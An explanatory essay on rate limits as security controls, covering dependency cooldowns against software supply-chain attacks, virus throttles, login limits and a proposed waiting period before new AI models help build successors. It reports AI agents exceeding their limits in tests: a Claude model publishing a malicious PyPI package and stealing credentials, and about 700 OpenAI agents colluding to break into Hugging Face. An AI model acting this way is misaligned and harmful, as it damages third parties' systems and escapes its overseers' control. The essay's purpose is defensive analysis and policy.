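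With only ten attacks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, even if Woodruff had drawn them at random. Choosing prominent attacks probably also makes cooldowns look more effective than they are, because it excludes attacks that nobody has noticed, which are the ones that outlast a cooldown.

Later counts gave similar results. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents and found that people usually caught the malicious version within hours, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026). Datadog, a monitoring company, puts the time at about three hours for the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026, and about four hours for an earlier attack known as s1ngularity. But GitHub's review also covers only attacks that became known, and it probably includes some of Woodruff's cases. The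 widely reported incidents are a small fraction of the total, since GitHub's database gained more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole login details from machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages by the same publishers. Arnica's *Using SBOM Search for SSCS Attacks* reports that the worm infected more than 40 packages and could infect up to 20 per publisher. A second version appeared on 24 November. According to the security company Xygeni, this version also reached Maven Central, a Java registry, because an automatic process copied infected packages there.

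Cooldowns could stop such a worm even if some publishers don't use them. Suppose each infected publisher would normally infect three others before the registry removes the malicious releases. If more than two-thirds of publishers wait until after the removal, each infection leads to fewer than one new infection on average, and the worm dies out.

Waiting also reduces how many rounds the worm can complete, because it needs a new installation before it can steal the next set of login details. If people install each release an hour after it appears, the worm could complete 168 rounds in a week, but if everybody waits seven days, it completes only one. A mandated delay reduces cycle rate in the same way. However, the worm can still infect many packages in each round.

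### XZ Utils and the attacker who waited

Cooldowns do much less against a patient attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in most Linux systems, and gaining its maintainer's trust. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, also contained it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, publicly disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

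The discovery came 34 days after the first malicious release and 20 days after the second. If *t* is the number of days from release to discovery and *w* is the cooldown in days, a user who updates as soon as the cooldown allows is exposed for *t* − *w* days, or not at all if *w* is greater than *t*.

| Cooldown | Days exposed to 5.6.0 | Days exposed to 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 20 |
| 3 days | 31 | 17 |
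| 7 days | 27 | 13 |
| 14 days | 20 | 6 |
| 21 days | 13 | None |
| 30 days | 4 | None |
| 35 days | None | None |

A cooldown would have had to last about five weeks to cover both versions. A developer who waited that long for every package would get every ordinary improvement five weeks late. An attacker who has already spent two years on a plan can easily wait another week, which adds only 1% to the total time.

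XZ Utils reaches most users through Linux distributions rather than npm or PyPI, and some distributions impose much longer waits. A new Debian package first enters a version called unstable and normally moves to the testing version after 2 to 10 days. The stable version gets its updates through a separate process. The backdoor reached the unstable and testing versions but not the stable one.

Carlin Cherry, a GitHub product manager who works on Dependabot, told users that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers or a compromised build system, Help Net Security reports. An attacker can also program ordinary malware to stay inactive until the cooldown is over. The software company ActiveState expects this to become the default once cooldowns are common. Anyone who detects malware only by its effects would then miss it during the cooldown, but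 a scanner that reads the code may still find it.

### If everybody waits

Cooldowns might stop working if everybody used them. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) argues that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and get hacked. He doubts that a whole community could sustain this and considers it unfair to the people who install first.

Woodruff replies that security companies, maintainers and registries all have reasons to look for malicious releases before they reach users. The security companies make money by finding them quickly. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people will always want the newest version.

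Both sides' assumptions fit in one formula:

**Time until discovery = the smaller of s and w + u**

Waiting to install a new release protects users when scanners and researchers can find a problem during the wait. If they need three hours after publication and everybody waits a week, the registry can remove the release before any user installs it. If they never find the problem, users discover it a week later than they would have without the wait. They still take just as long to notice it after installing the release, so the attacker has as much time to exploit them as before.

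In a forum thread on Paterson's essay, Woodruff says parties that scan software detected recent attacks on Trivy, a security tool, and LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. He says the discovery didn't depend on the users who fell victim. GitHub credits the community with catching the chalk and debug attack, which could mean either victims or researchers noticed it first.

Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor as a user of Debian's unstable version, while investigating why logins were using too much computing power. If he and everyone else had waited 35 days to install version 5.6.0, he might well have found the backdoor 35 days later. The 35-day row in the table therefore applies only to someone who waits while others install the release immediately.

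So the reply to Paterson is convincing for malware that scanners can recognize but weak for a carefully hidden backdoor. Most known attacks use recognizable malware, but no one knows how many carefully hidden backdoors remain undiscovered.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for a time before making it public. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during the wait. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, so they could object before anyone was harmed if a thief had used their account. With a cooldown, maintainers can object only after the release is public, and this helps only people who waited to install it. According to Brockmeier, Woodruff agrees that upload queues would be better but thinks publishers would be reluctant to give up instant releases.

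A queue also delays honest publishers more. One reader of Brockmeier's article describes adding a feature that requires changing three or four packages, each of which depends on the one before. If every release had to wait seven days before its author could use it in the next, a chain of four would take 28 days. Another reader suggests that developers who request an exact version should get it immediately.

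*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes releasing new versions to users in stages, which would spread the risk of going first. Its author considered adding that waiting also favours attacks like the one on XZ Utils. A participant in the discussion describes a stricter version of the queue, in which only security scanners can see a new release until they approve it. Ordinary users would then not have to serve as testers, but they also could not notice what the scanners missed.

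### Letting urgent fixes through

Any delay in installing new releases also delays the fixes they contain. When a security fix comes out, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. One of Brockmeier's readers points out that language models make this much faster, so a user who waits a week may be running software with a flaw that attackers can already exploit.

The risk of waiting depends on the flaw. In another reader's example, attackers can test only 1% of websites a day, so a website that stays vulnerable for seven days has about a 7% chance of being attacked. But if the flaw lets an attack spread by itself, the same website might be attacked within minutes.

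Most update bots exempt security fixes for this reason. When GitHub publishes an advisory (a public warning about a flaw), Dependabot immediately proposes the fixed version. It also overrides the cooldowns of two JavaScript package managers, pnpm and Yarn, for that update. The exemption doesn't help when a publisher fixes a flaw without announcing it, because the tools delay that release like any other update.

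If a publisher can exempt a release from the delay by marking it as urgent, so can a thief with the publisher's login details. One of Brockmeier's readers raises this problem with Debian, where the person uploading a package declares its urgency. An advisory is a better test if someone other than the publisher has to approve it, and a false advisory would draw attention to the malicious release. But another reader objects that anybody can issue an advisory, so the exemption is only as reliable as the process for checking advisories.

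Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language, has an experimental cooldown on new releases that developers can skip by naming the exact version they want. A thief can't trigger this exemption alone but could persuade a developer to use it.

Ordinary updates cause less trouble. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that routes all its downloads through a server that blocks npm and PyPI packages until they are seven days old. In its first twelve days, the server refused 71 downloads, about six a day. The ones Jurković checked were normal releases. This would be expected even if the wait works, since nearly all new releases are harmless, but it means developers face the inconvenience every day and see the benefit perhaps once in several years.

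### A malicious package published by an AI

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left them connected.

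The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that the package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and that it ran on 15 real systems. One of the 15 belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages from PyPI. The package stole login details from that company, and the model used them to reach more of the company's systems.

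A two-hour cooldown would have lasted longer than the package was available, so it would have kept the package off any of the 15 systems that used it. A seven-day cooldown would have left a very large margin. Thinking faster would not have helped the AI during the wait, because it could not make the release look older and PyPI had already found it.

A scanner can't use a cooldown itself, because Woodruff's reply to Paterson relies on scanners examining releases while everybody else waits. Its owner has to protect it another way, such as by running packages on an isolated machine with no valuable login details. Some of the other 14 systems may also have been scanners, since few people would have had a reason to install a brand-new package within an hour. If most of them were, cooldowns would have prevented little of the harm. An upload queue would have kept the package from the public, but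 scanners would still have run it.

Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt to write his survey of cooldowns, wants every package manager to support them so that people have time to respond to automated attacks. PyPI's response time of about an hour in this case supports his argument, but this attack was easy to catch. A more capable AI could spend time before publication making a release look harmless, and a cooldown doesn't limit that preparation. The AI might not be able to repeat the XZ Utils attack much faster than a person, because maintainers take time to trust a new contributor, but it could try to win the trust of many maintainers at once.

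AI systems also install packages. A package manager applies its settings whoever suggested the package, so ActiveState, which sells software for managing packages, overstates the problem when it says that a cooldown in a project's settings doesn't bind a coding agent that suggests a package for a developer to install. The cooldown does fail on machines where nobody has turned it on or where the package manager is too old to understand the setting. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an attack in which an old version of pnpm had ignored the cooldown. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognize a setting. A company-wide server like the one Jurković describes avoids these gaps by checking every download that passes through it.

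### Which tools and registries make people wait

Nesbitt's survey covers package managers, which fetch the code, and update tools, which suggest newer versions.

| Tool | Cooldown in 2026 |
|---|---|
| npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno (JavaScript) | Available |
| pip, uv and Poetry (Python) | Available |
| Bundler (Ruby) and Hex (Elixir) | Available |
| Cargo (Rust) | Experimental |
| Go, Composer (PHP) and pub (Dart) | Under discussion |
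| Maven and Gradle (Java), Swift Package Manager | No discussion found |
| Dependabot | Three days by default, except for security fixes |
| Renovate | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings |
| Snyk | 21 days for automatic upgrade proposals, which users can't change |
| VS Code editor | Two hours by default for automatic updates to extensions |

Before waiting became the default, few projects chose it. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with Dependabot, about 9%, turned on its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, most often for seven days. None had dropped it completely by the end of April. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day default in July, so many more projects now wait without having decided to. The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned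 Package Adoption* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying that three days outlasts most attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. Projects can choose another length or turn the wait off.

Neither npm nor PyPI delays all new releases. Gem.coop, a smaller registry for Ruby packages, offers an optional address where new versions appear only after 48 hours. From January 2027, npm will require a person to approve releases submitted with a certain kind of automated login, according to The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This requirement should help against attackers who steal only that login, but it would not stop a malicious maintainer such as Jia Tan, who could approve the release.

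SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Without that rule, an attacker could get around a cooldown by adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release, because a tool that checked only the release's age would accept the file. PyPI knows of no confirmed attack that used this method.

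Dependabot has a similar gap for GitHub Actions, which are packages that automate work on GitHub. It measures their age from the date of the underlying code change instead of the date of release. In Nesbitt's example, a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown, even though the public has had only one day to inspect it.

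## Speed limits on single machines and accounts against attackers who use many

A cooldown slows a worm by making each machine wait before it installs a new release. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at HP Labs in Bristol, proposed instead limiting how fast an infected machine can contact new machines. His program, the virus throttle, works very well on the machine that runs it, but its effect on a whole outbreak depends on how many machines run it, because infected machines without it still spread the worm at full speed. Limits on single accounts have a similar weakness, since an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts, stay within the limit on each, and still make millions of attempts a day.

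### How the virus throttle works

Many worms of the time spread by scanning. An infected machine tried one internet address after another and copied the worm to any machine that had a particular flaw. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an uninfected one makes new connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently, such as its mail server.

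*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses. Connections to those addresses go through immediately, however many there are. A connection to a new address goes through if the list has a free place and otherwise joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue and replaces the oldest address on the list with that connection's address. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest address to make room for a new one.

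Suppose someone opens a web page that loads material from four servers her computer hasn't contacted recently. The list has one free place, so the first connection goes through immediately and the other three follow over the next three seconds. She might notice the page is a little slow. If a worm tried to connect to 200 new addresses in a second, nearly all of those connections would be held in the queue.

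When the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all new connections from the machine. A queue that long is a sign of a worm, since in normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful.

If a program tries s new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by s − 1 a second:

**Time until cut-off = 100 / (s − 1)**

For a test worm that tried 20 addresses a second, the formula gives a cut-off time of 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, during which the throttle let five connections through. Faster worms reached the cut-off sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because they scanned in bursts. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection.

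Researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no problems, and early results from a larger trial were also good. Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded office traffic through a simulated throttle, which flagged no legitimate traffic as a virus. Those results are more than twenty years old, and many web pages now load material from dozens of servers. A list of five would cause noticeable delays, so the limits would have to be looser.

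A worm that tries only one new address a second never builds up a queue, so it can continue indefinitely, but it spreads much more slowly than an ordinary worm. Twycross and Williamson cite an estimate that the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, or about one in every 57,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses at the time. In their test, Slammer tried 850 addresses a second. At that rate, an infected machine would find a vulnerable one about every 67 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double every 47 seconds. At one address a second, it would double every 11 hours. So if every machine had a throttle, people would have days instead of minutes to respond, even to a worm designed to stay within the limit.

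### When only some machines have a throttle

It is unlikely that every machine would have one. Jamil and Chen, in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, use a model from the study of infectious diseases to work out what happens otherwise. Without throttles, the number of infected machines grows according to

**dI/dt = β × I × (N − I)**

where I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable machines, including those already infected, and β is the rate at which one infected machine infects any particular vulnerable one. Early in an outbreak, nearly all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected, so N − I is close to N and the outbreak grows exponentially at a rate of βN.

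Now suppose that a share q of the machines have a throttle that lets nothing through. The worm can still infect those machines, but it can't spread from them. Only the share 1 − q can pass it on, so the growth rate falls to

**(1 − q) × βN**

If an outbreak would double every ten minutes without throttles, the model gives these times, starting from one infected machine without a throttle:

| Machines with a throttle | Outbreak doubles every | Time until 1,024 machines are spreading the worm | Time until 1,024 machines are infected |
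|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| 75% | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 11 hours |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 7 days | 58 hours |

Covering half the machines only doubles the time until a given number are spreading the worm, while covering 90% multiplies it by ten. Most of the benefit comes from covering the last few machines. In the third column, going from no coverage to 50% adds 100 minutes, whereas going from 90% to 99% adds about six days. The times in the last column are shorter because the count there includes infected machines whose throttles keep them from spreading the worm.

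Jamil and Chen say that throttling slows an outbreak exponentially as the share of throttled machines increases. They also summarize a 2004 study by Wong and colleagues that found a linear slowdown. Both descriptions can fit the same formula, because the growth rate falls linearly as that share increases, but the number of infected machines at a given time depends exponentially on the growth rate. After 100 minutes in the example, 1,024 machines would be infected with no throttles, 63 with half the machines throttled and 11 with 90% throttled.

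How much speed limits help depends on how soon another defence arrives. Jamil and Chen note that antivirus companies may need hours or days to produce and distribute a signature, the pattern their software uses to recognize a new worm. If that takes ten hours, limiting half the machines achieves very little, because the outbreak can double 30 times, enough to reach every vulnerable machine. With limits on 90% of machines, it doubles only six times and infects about 630 machines.

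Twycross and Williamson tested throttling on different shares of machines by releasing the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16, with ten runs at each level. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes on average to infect them all. Throttling 25% or 50% of the machines did not slow it down. At 75%, it infected only about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes, and at 100% it didn't spread.

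The result at 50% is worse than the model predicts. Even in such a small network, the infection should have taken about 35 minutes instead of 20. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there were so few machines and runs. The throttles also cut the worm's traffic by more than half, which may have relieved congestion and let the unthrottled machines scan faster.

### Who would install it

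An outgoing limit does little for the owner who installs it, because the machine can still catch the worm. The benefit goes to the machines it would have infected next. Twycross and Williamson acknowledge that installing a throttle looks altruistic. Owners who don't care about other people's machines have little reason to do it, and the model shows how much damage a minority of unthrottled machines can do. Jamil and Chen add that a worm may be able to disable the throttle on a machine it has infected.

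A limit in a router, which passes traffic between networks, can cover many machines, and an infected machine behind the router can't simply switch the limit off. Wong and colleagues found that limits worked best at backbone routers, which carry traffic for large parts of the internet. Jamil and Chen object that the analysis was approximate and assumed a network in which everything connects through a central hub. In such a network, a limit at the hub catches all the traffic, but the real internet has no such hub.

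A router can also limit incoming traffic, which protects the network whose owner installed it. Jamil and Chen simulated ten networks with 120,000 machines in total, using figures for the Slammer worm. They assumed that routers would need time to recognize incoming worm traffic, so the incoming limit began only when an unrestricted outbreak would have reached a quarter of the machines. Limiting traffic in both directions was still much more effective than limiting outgoing traffic alone because it nearly isolated the protected networks from the rest, although the worm still spread quickly outside them.

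### Capping the total instead of the rate

Some defences stop a scanning machine altogether. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, report that their method stops one after fewer than ten attempts, with very few false alarms. The number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect is, on average,

**M × p**

where M is the total number of addresses it tries and p is the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. If M is at most ten, each infection leads to fewer than one new infection unless at least a tenth of all addresses are vulnerable, so the worm dies out. A rate limit on its own can't achieve this, because M keeps rising for as long as the machine stays infected.

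Limits on single machines work unusually well against worms, because a worm typically starts with few machines and has to infect the rest through connections that the limit slows or blocks. An attacker who already controls 10,000 machines can have each one make one new connection a second. The throttle delays none of them, and together they make 10,000 connections a second, 50 times as many as a single machine infected with Nimda.

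### Ten login attempts a day

Many services limit failed logins to stop people from guessing passwords. Suppose a service protects each account with a random six-digit code and allows ten attempts a day. Guessing the code for one particular account would take 500,000 attempts on average, or 137 years.

If the service has a million accounts, an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into can make ten attempts a day on each, or ten million in total. Each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so on average the attacker gets into ten accounts a day without exceeding the limit on any of them. Letting customers choose their own codes makes this worse, because many choose the same ones. If one customer in a thousand uses one of the ten most popular codes, the attacker can get into 1,000 accounts on the first day by trying those ten codes on every account.

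The limit protects each customer well, since the chance of a break-in to any one account on a given day is only one in 100,000 when the codes are random. But the operator is responsible for all the accounts and still faces ten break-ins a day. Delaying every attempt by an hour would not change this if the attacker can have attempts pending on all the accounts at once.

To reduce the total, the service has to count failures across accounts, and one way is to count them by internet address. With a limit of 100 failures a day per address, an attacker would need 100,000 addresses to make ten million attempts in a day. That makes the attack harder, except for someone who already controls that many infected machines. The limit also affects honest people who share an address. If one login in twenty fails because of a typing mistake, an office of 5,000 people behind one address would produce 250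 failures in a morning and be locked out.

The service could instead watch the total number of failed logins. If a million customers log in once a day and one login in twenty fails, the normal total is 50,000, and an attack with ten million attempts stands out immediately. If the service reacts when failures rise by a tenth, the attacker has to stay below 5,000 attempts a day to avoid a reaction. At that rate, they get into one account every 200 days instead of ten every day.

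But if the service responds by refusing all logins, anyone willing to make 5,000 wrong guesses can shut out a million customers. If it instead asks everyone for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone, honest customers can still get in, except those who have lost their phone. The service could limit this inconvenience by asking only when a login comes from an unfamiliar device.

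A charge for each attempt also works across accounts, even if the service doesn't know who is making the attempts. At one cent each, ten million attempts a day would cost $100,000, or $10,000 for each account opened, while a customer who mistypes a code would pay a cent. Instead of charging money, some systems make the user's machine solve a small puzzle. This deters attackers less when they use other people's infected machines, because the owners pay for the electricity.

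### The scale of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows how much such a group can do in parallel. OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents and should have kept them isolated from each other. But between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

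By these figures, the group averaged about 570 messages an hour, or one every six seconds. The average agent sent fewer than 60 in total, about one every two hours. Activity peaked on 11 July and many agents joined late, so the busiest agents must have sent messages more often. Still, limiting each agent to one message a minute would have affected few of them, except during bursts. It would have allowed 1,200 agents to send 72,000 messages an hour, more than they sent in five days. A cap of 100 an hour for the whole group would have prevented more than four-fifths of the messages.

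The agents also divided up the work instead of repeating the same attempt 1,200 times, and METR found that they reached milestones none of them could have reached alone. While it was active, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments. A speed limit on each agent does not prevent this division of labour, because each one needs to do only a small part.

Reviewing so much activity was difficult even after the attack. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Just reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 24 eight-hour days.

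### Recognizing one actor behind many channels

A limit on an actor's total works only if the operator recognizes which channels belong to that actor. Suppose a service allows each customer 1,000 actions a day and an attacker has 1,000 accounts. If the service links a share r of the n accounts to each other and treats the rest as separate customers, the attacker gets

**n × (1 − r) + 1**

times the normal allowance. Linking 90% of the accounts still leaves 101 allowances, or 101,000 actions a day. Linking 99% leaves 11, and only at 99.9% does the attacker come down to two. As with the throttle, the few channels that the defence misses do most of the damage.

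Linking accounts too readily can also harm honest customers. Family members may share an address and a bank card, and a company's employees may all act similarly at nine in the morning. If the service has a million honest customers and wrongly links 0.1% of them to somebody else, 1,000 people will find that a stranger has used part of their allowance.

Operators who know their customers can more easily apply a limit to each person instead of each account. A stock exchange that draws one random delay per trader, so that duplicate orders gain nothing, can use its register of members to identify traders. A bank checks identity documents before opening an account. A public software registry or an email provider usually accepts anyone with an email address, so an attacker can easily create new identities. Requiring documents would make this harder, but it would also exclude people who lack documents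 or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

An operator can avoid the question of identity by capping everyone's combined total. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) describes such a limit on failed connections in computer networks. Infected machines have unusually many failures because a worm trying random addresses usually can't connect. One version allows some machines a high failure rate as long as the average for the whole network stays low. If the network has 1,000 machines and the permitted average is one failure a minute per machine, the total can reach 1,000 failures a minute, whether one machine is infected or 500.

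Honest users share that total with the attacker, so a worm that uses it up can delay their connections too. An attacker can also get around a limit on failures by preparing a list of working addresses in advance, since the machines would then produce few failures.

It isn't always clear which AI agents should count as one actor. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on several models, had different tasks and started separately. OpenAI had launched all of them, so it could have applied one limit to them together without checking whether they were cooperating. An outside service would have needed some sign of their common origin, such as a shared account or a label from the company running them. A limit based on cooperation would be harder to apply, because the group of 1,200 formed only after the agents had started work.

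Even a perfect record of who owns each channel doesn't reveal who controls it. The machines that Nimda infected belonged to many different people, and the Shai-Hulud worm published its malicious packages from the accounts of real publishers, so an identity check would have correctly found different owners. To link such channels, an operator has to look at what they do, for example whether hundreds of accounts begin sending money to the same new recipient. A delay can help if the operator uses it to compare pending actions across accounts, since a transfer that looks ordinary by itself may look suspicious beside 500 others like it. But an attacker who plans ahead can vary the amounts, recipients and timing to make the accounts harder to link.

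## A waiting period before a new AI model may help build the next

An outside service has to guess which accounts belong to the same AI. The company that trained the AI has less need to guess, because it decides what its own copies of the AI work on. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay that relies on this control, under which a new model would have to wait before it could help build better ones.

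### The loop and the proposed limit

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a wide range of such work. At one end, models write code for filtering training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with nobody intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

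The milder form, in which models assist researchers, already seems to speed up research. According to techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog critical of the proposal, METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to models assisting researchers instead of working alone.

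In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would stop companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. This speed limit is one of his five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and a broader effort to pace AI development. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

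Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The period applies to each new model that advances the frontier and starts when the model's training ends, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety and security work is exempt. The German site F-News reports in *Anthropic bremst* (2026) that Anthropic can use a new model for this work as soon as it has cleared the model for internal use.

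Amodei first wants to prevent the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor immediately. He says even a limited delay would prevent this (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him comparing the delay to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. He also wants to keep people involved and give them time to test each model. If every model joined the research the day after its training, people would have less and less time to understand what each one could do.

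### What the wait slows

The wait slows the handover from one model to the next. If a model takes b days to build a better one, and the better one then waits w days before starting on its own successor, the company can complete at most

**365 / (b + w)**

handovers a year. This is the cycle rate, with building time in place of reaction latency.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
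|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 14-day wait changes little as long as building a model takes months. If AI ever cut the building time to a day, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of handovers from 365 a year to 24, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to six. The comparison with a control rod is reasonable because the wait has the most effect when the loop runs fastest.

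Unlike a delay on a stock exchange, the waiting period also limits how much the new model can plan ahead, because planning experiments to make AI more capable is itself capabilities research. Slowing the hardware an AI runs on would also limit its planning.

During the wait, people and earlier models can still prepare 60 days' worth of experiments for the new model to start on day 61. They can also do the tasks that the old model handles almost as well and save the hardest problems for the new one. The rule doesn't limit parallel action either, so once the wait ends, the company can run as many copies of the new model as its computers allow.

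### How much time it would buy

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

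They used the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A takeoff model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), describes some assumptions of what is probably the same version. In that version, computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. AI models' research taste, or judgment about which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by July 2027.

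Gould and Bostock explain the modest delay by pointing out that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The direct loss from one wait is

**Time lost = w × (1 − old speed / new speed)**

where the two speeds are how fast research goes with the old model and with the new one. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it 2.5 times as fast. A 60-day wait then costs 12 days of progress at the new speed. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, the same wait would cost 54 days.

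These losses add up, because each late model also makes its successors late. A much simpler model than theirs shows how. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the model in use, and that this ability would double every 120 days with no wait. With a wait of w days, the doubling time D becomes

**D = 120 × 2^(w / D)**

where 2^(w / D) is how many times as able the newest model is as the one in use. A 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 129 days and a 60-day wait lengthens it to 157. If superintelligence is four doublings away, the total delays are 37 and 146 days.

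The close match with Gould and Bostock's figures depends on the choice of four doublings, but not much on how fast AI is improving. The 60-day wait causes a delay of 134 days if ability would otherwise double every 60 days, and 155 days if it would double every 240 days. In the 120-day case, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and a two-year delay would require about 13 months.

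Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, published results for earlier milestones. He assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, made a rougher estimate.

| Estimate | Wait | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 14 days | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Lifland | 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
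| Gould and Bostock | 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Häggström | 14 days | Anthropic can no longer stop its AI | 84 days |
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Gould and Bostock | 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Häggström multiplied 14 days by six further generations of Claude, for a total of 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's total because he assumed that all progress stops during each wait and that nothing builds up to speed progress afterwards. He meant both assumptions to favour Anthropic, and he thinks six generations may be far too many. Even so, he finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

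Lifland's results and those of Gould and Bostock both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions. A different assumption about research taste can move the dates by much more than the wait does. In a post, ronbodkin argues that AI will be slow to learn which results matter outside the laboratory, because this is hard to measure. If that kind of judgment improves at a sixth of the usual rate, the forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

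A few months can also be a large share of the time remaining. If AI would otherwise reach that milestone in July 2027, a rule that started in January and delayed it by 3.5 months would lengthen the time left by about half.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. This is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but in Lifland's modelling it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

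### Longer waits and limits on computing power

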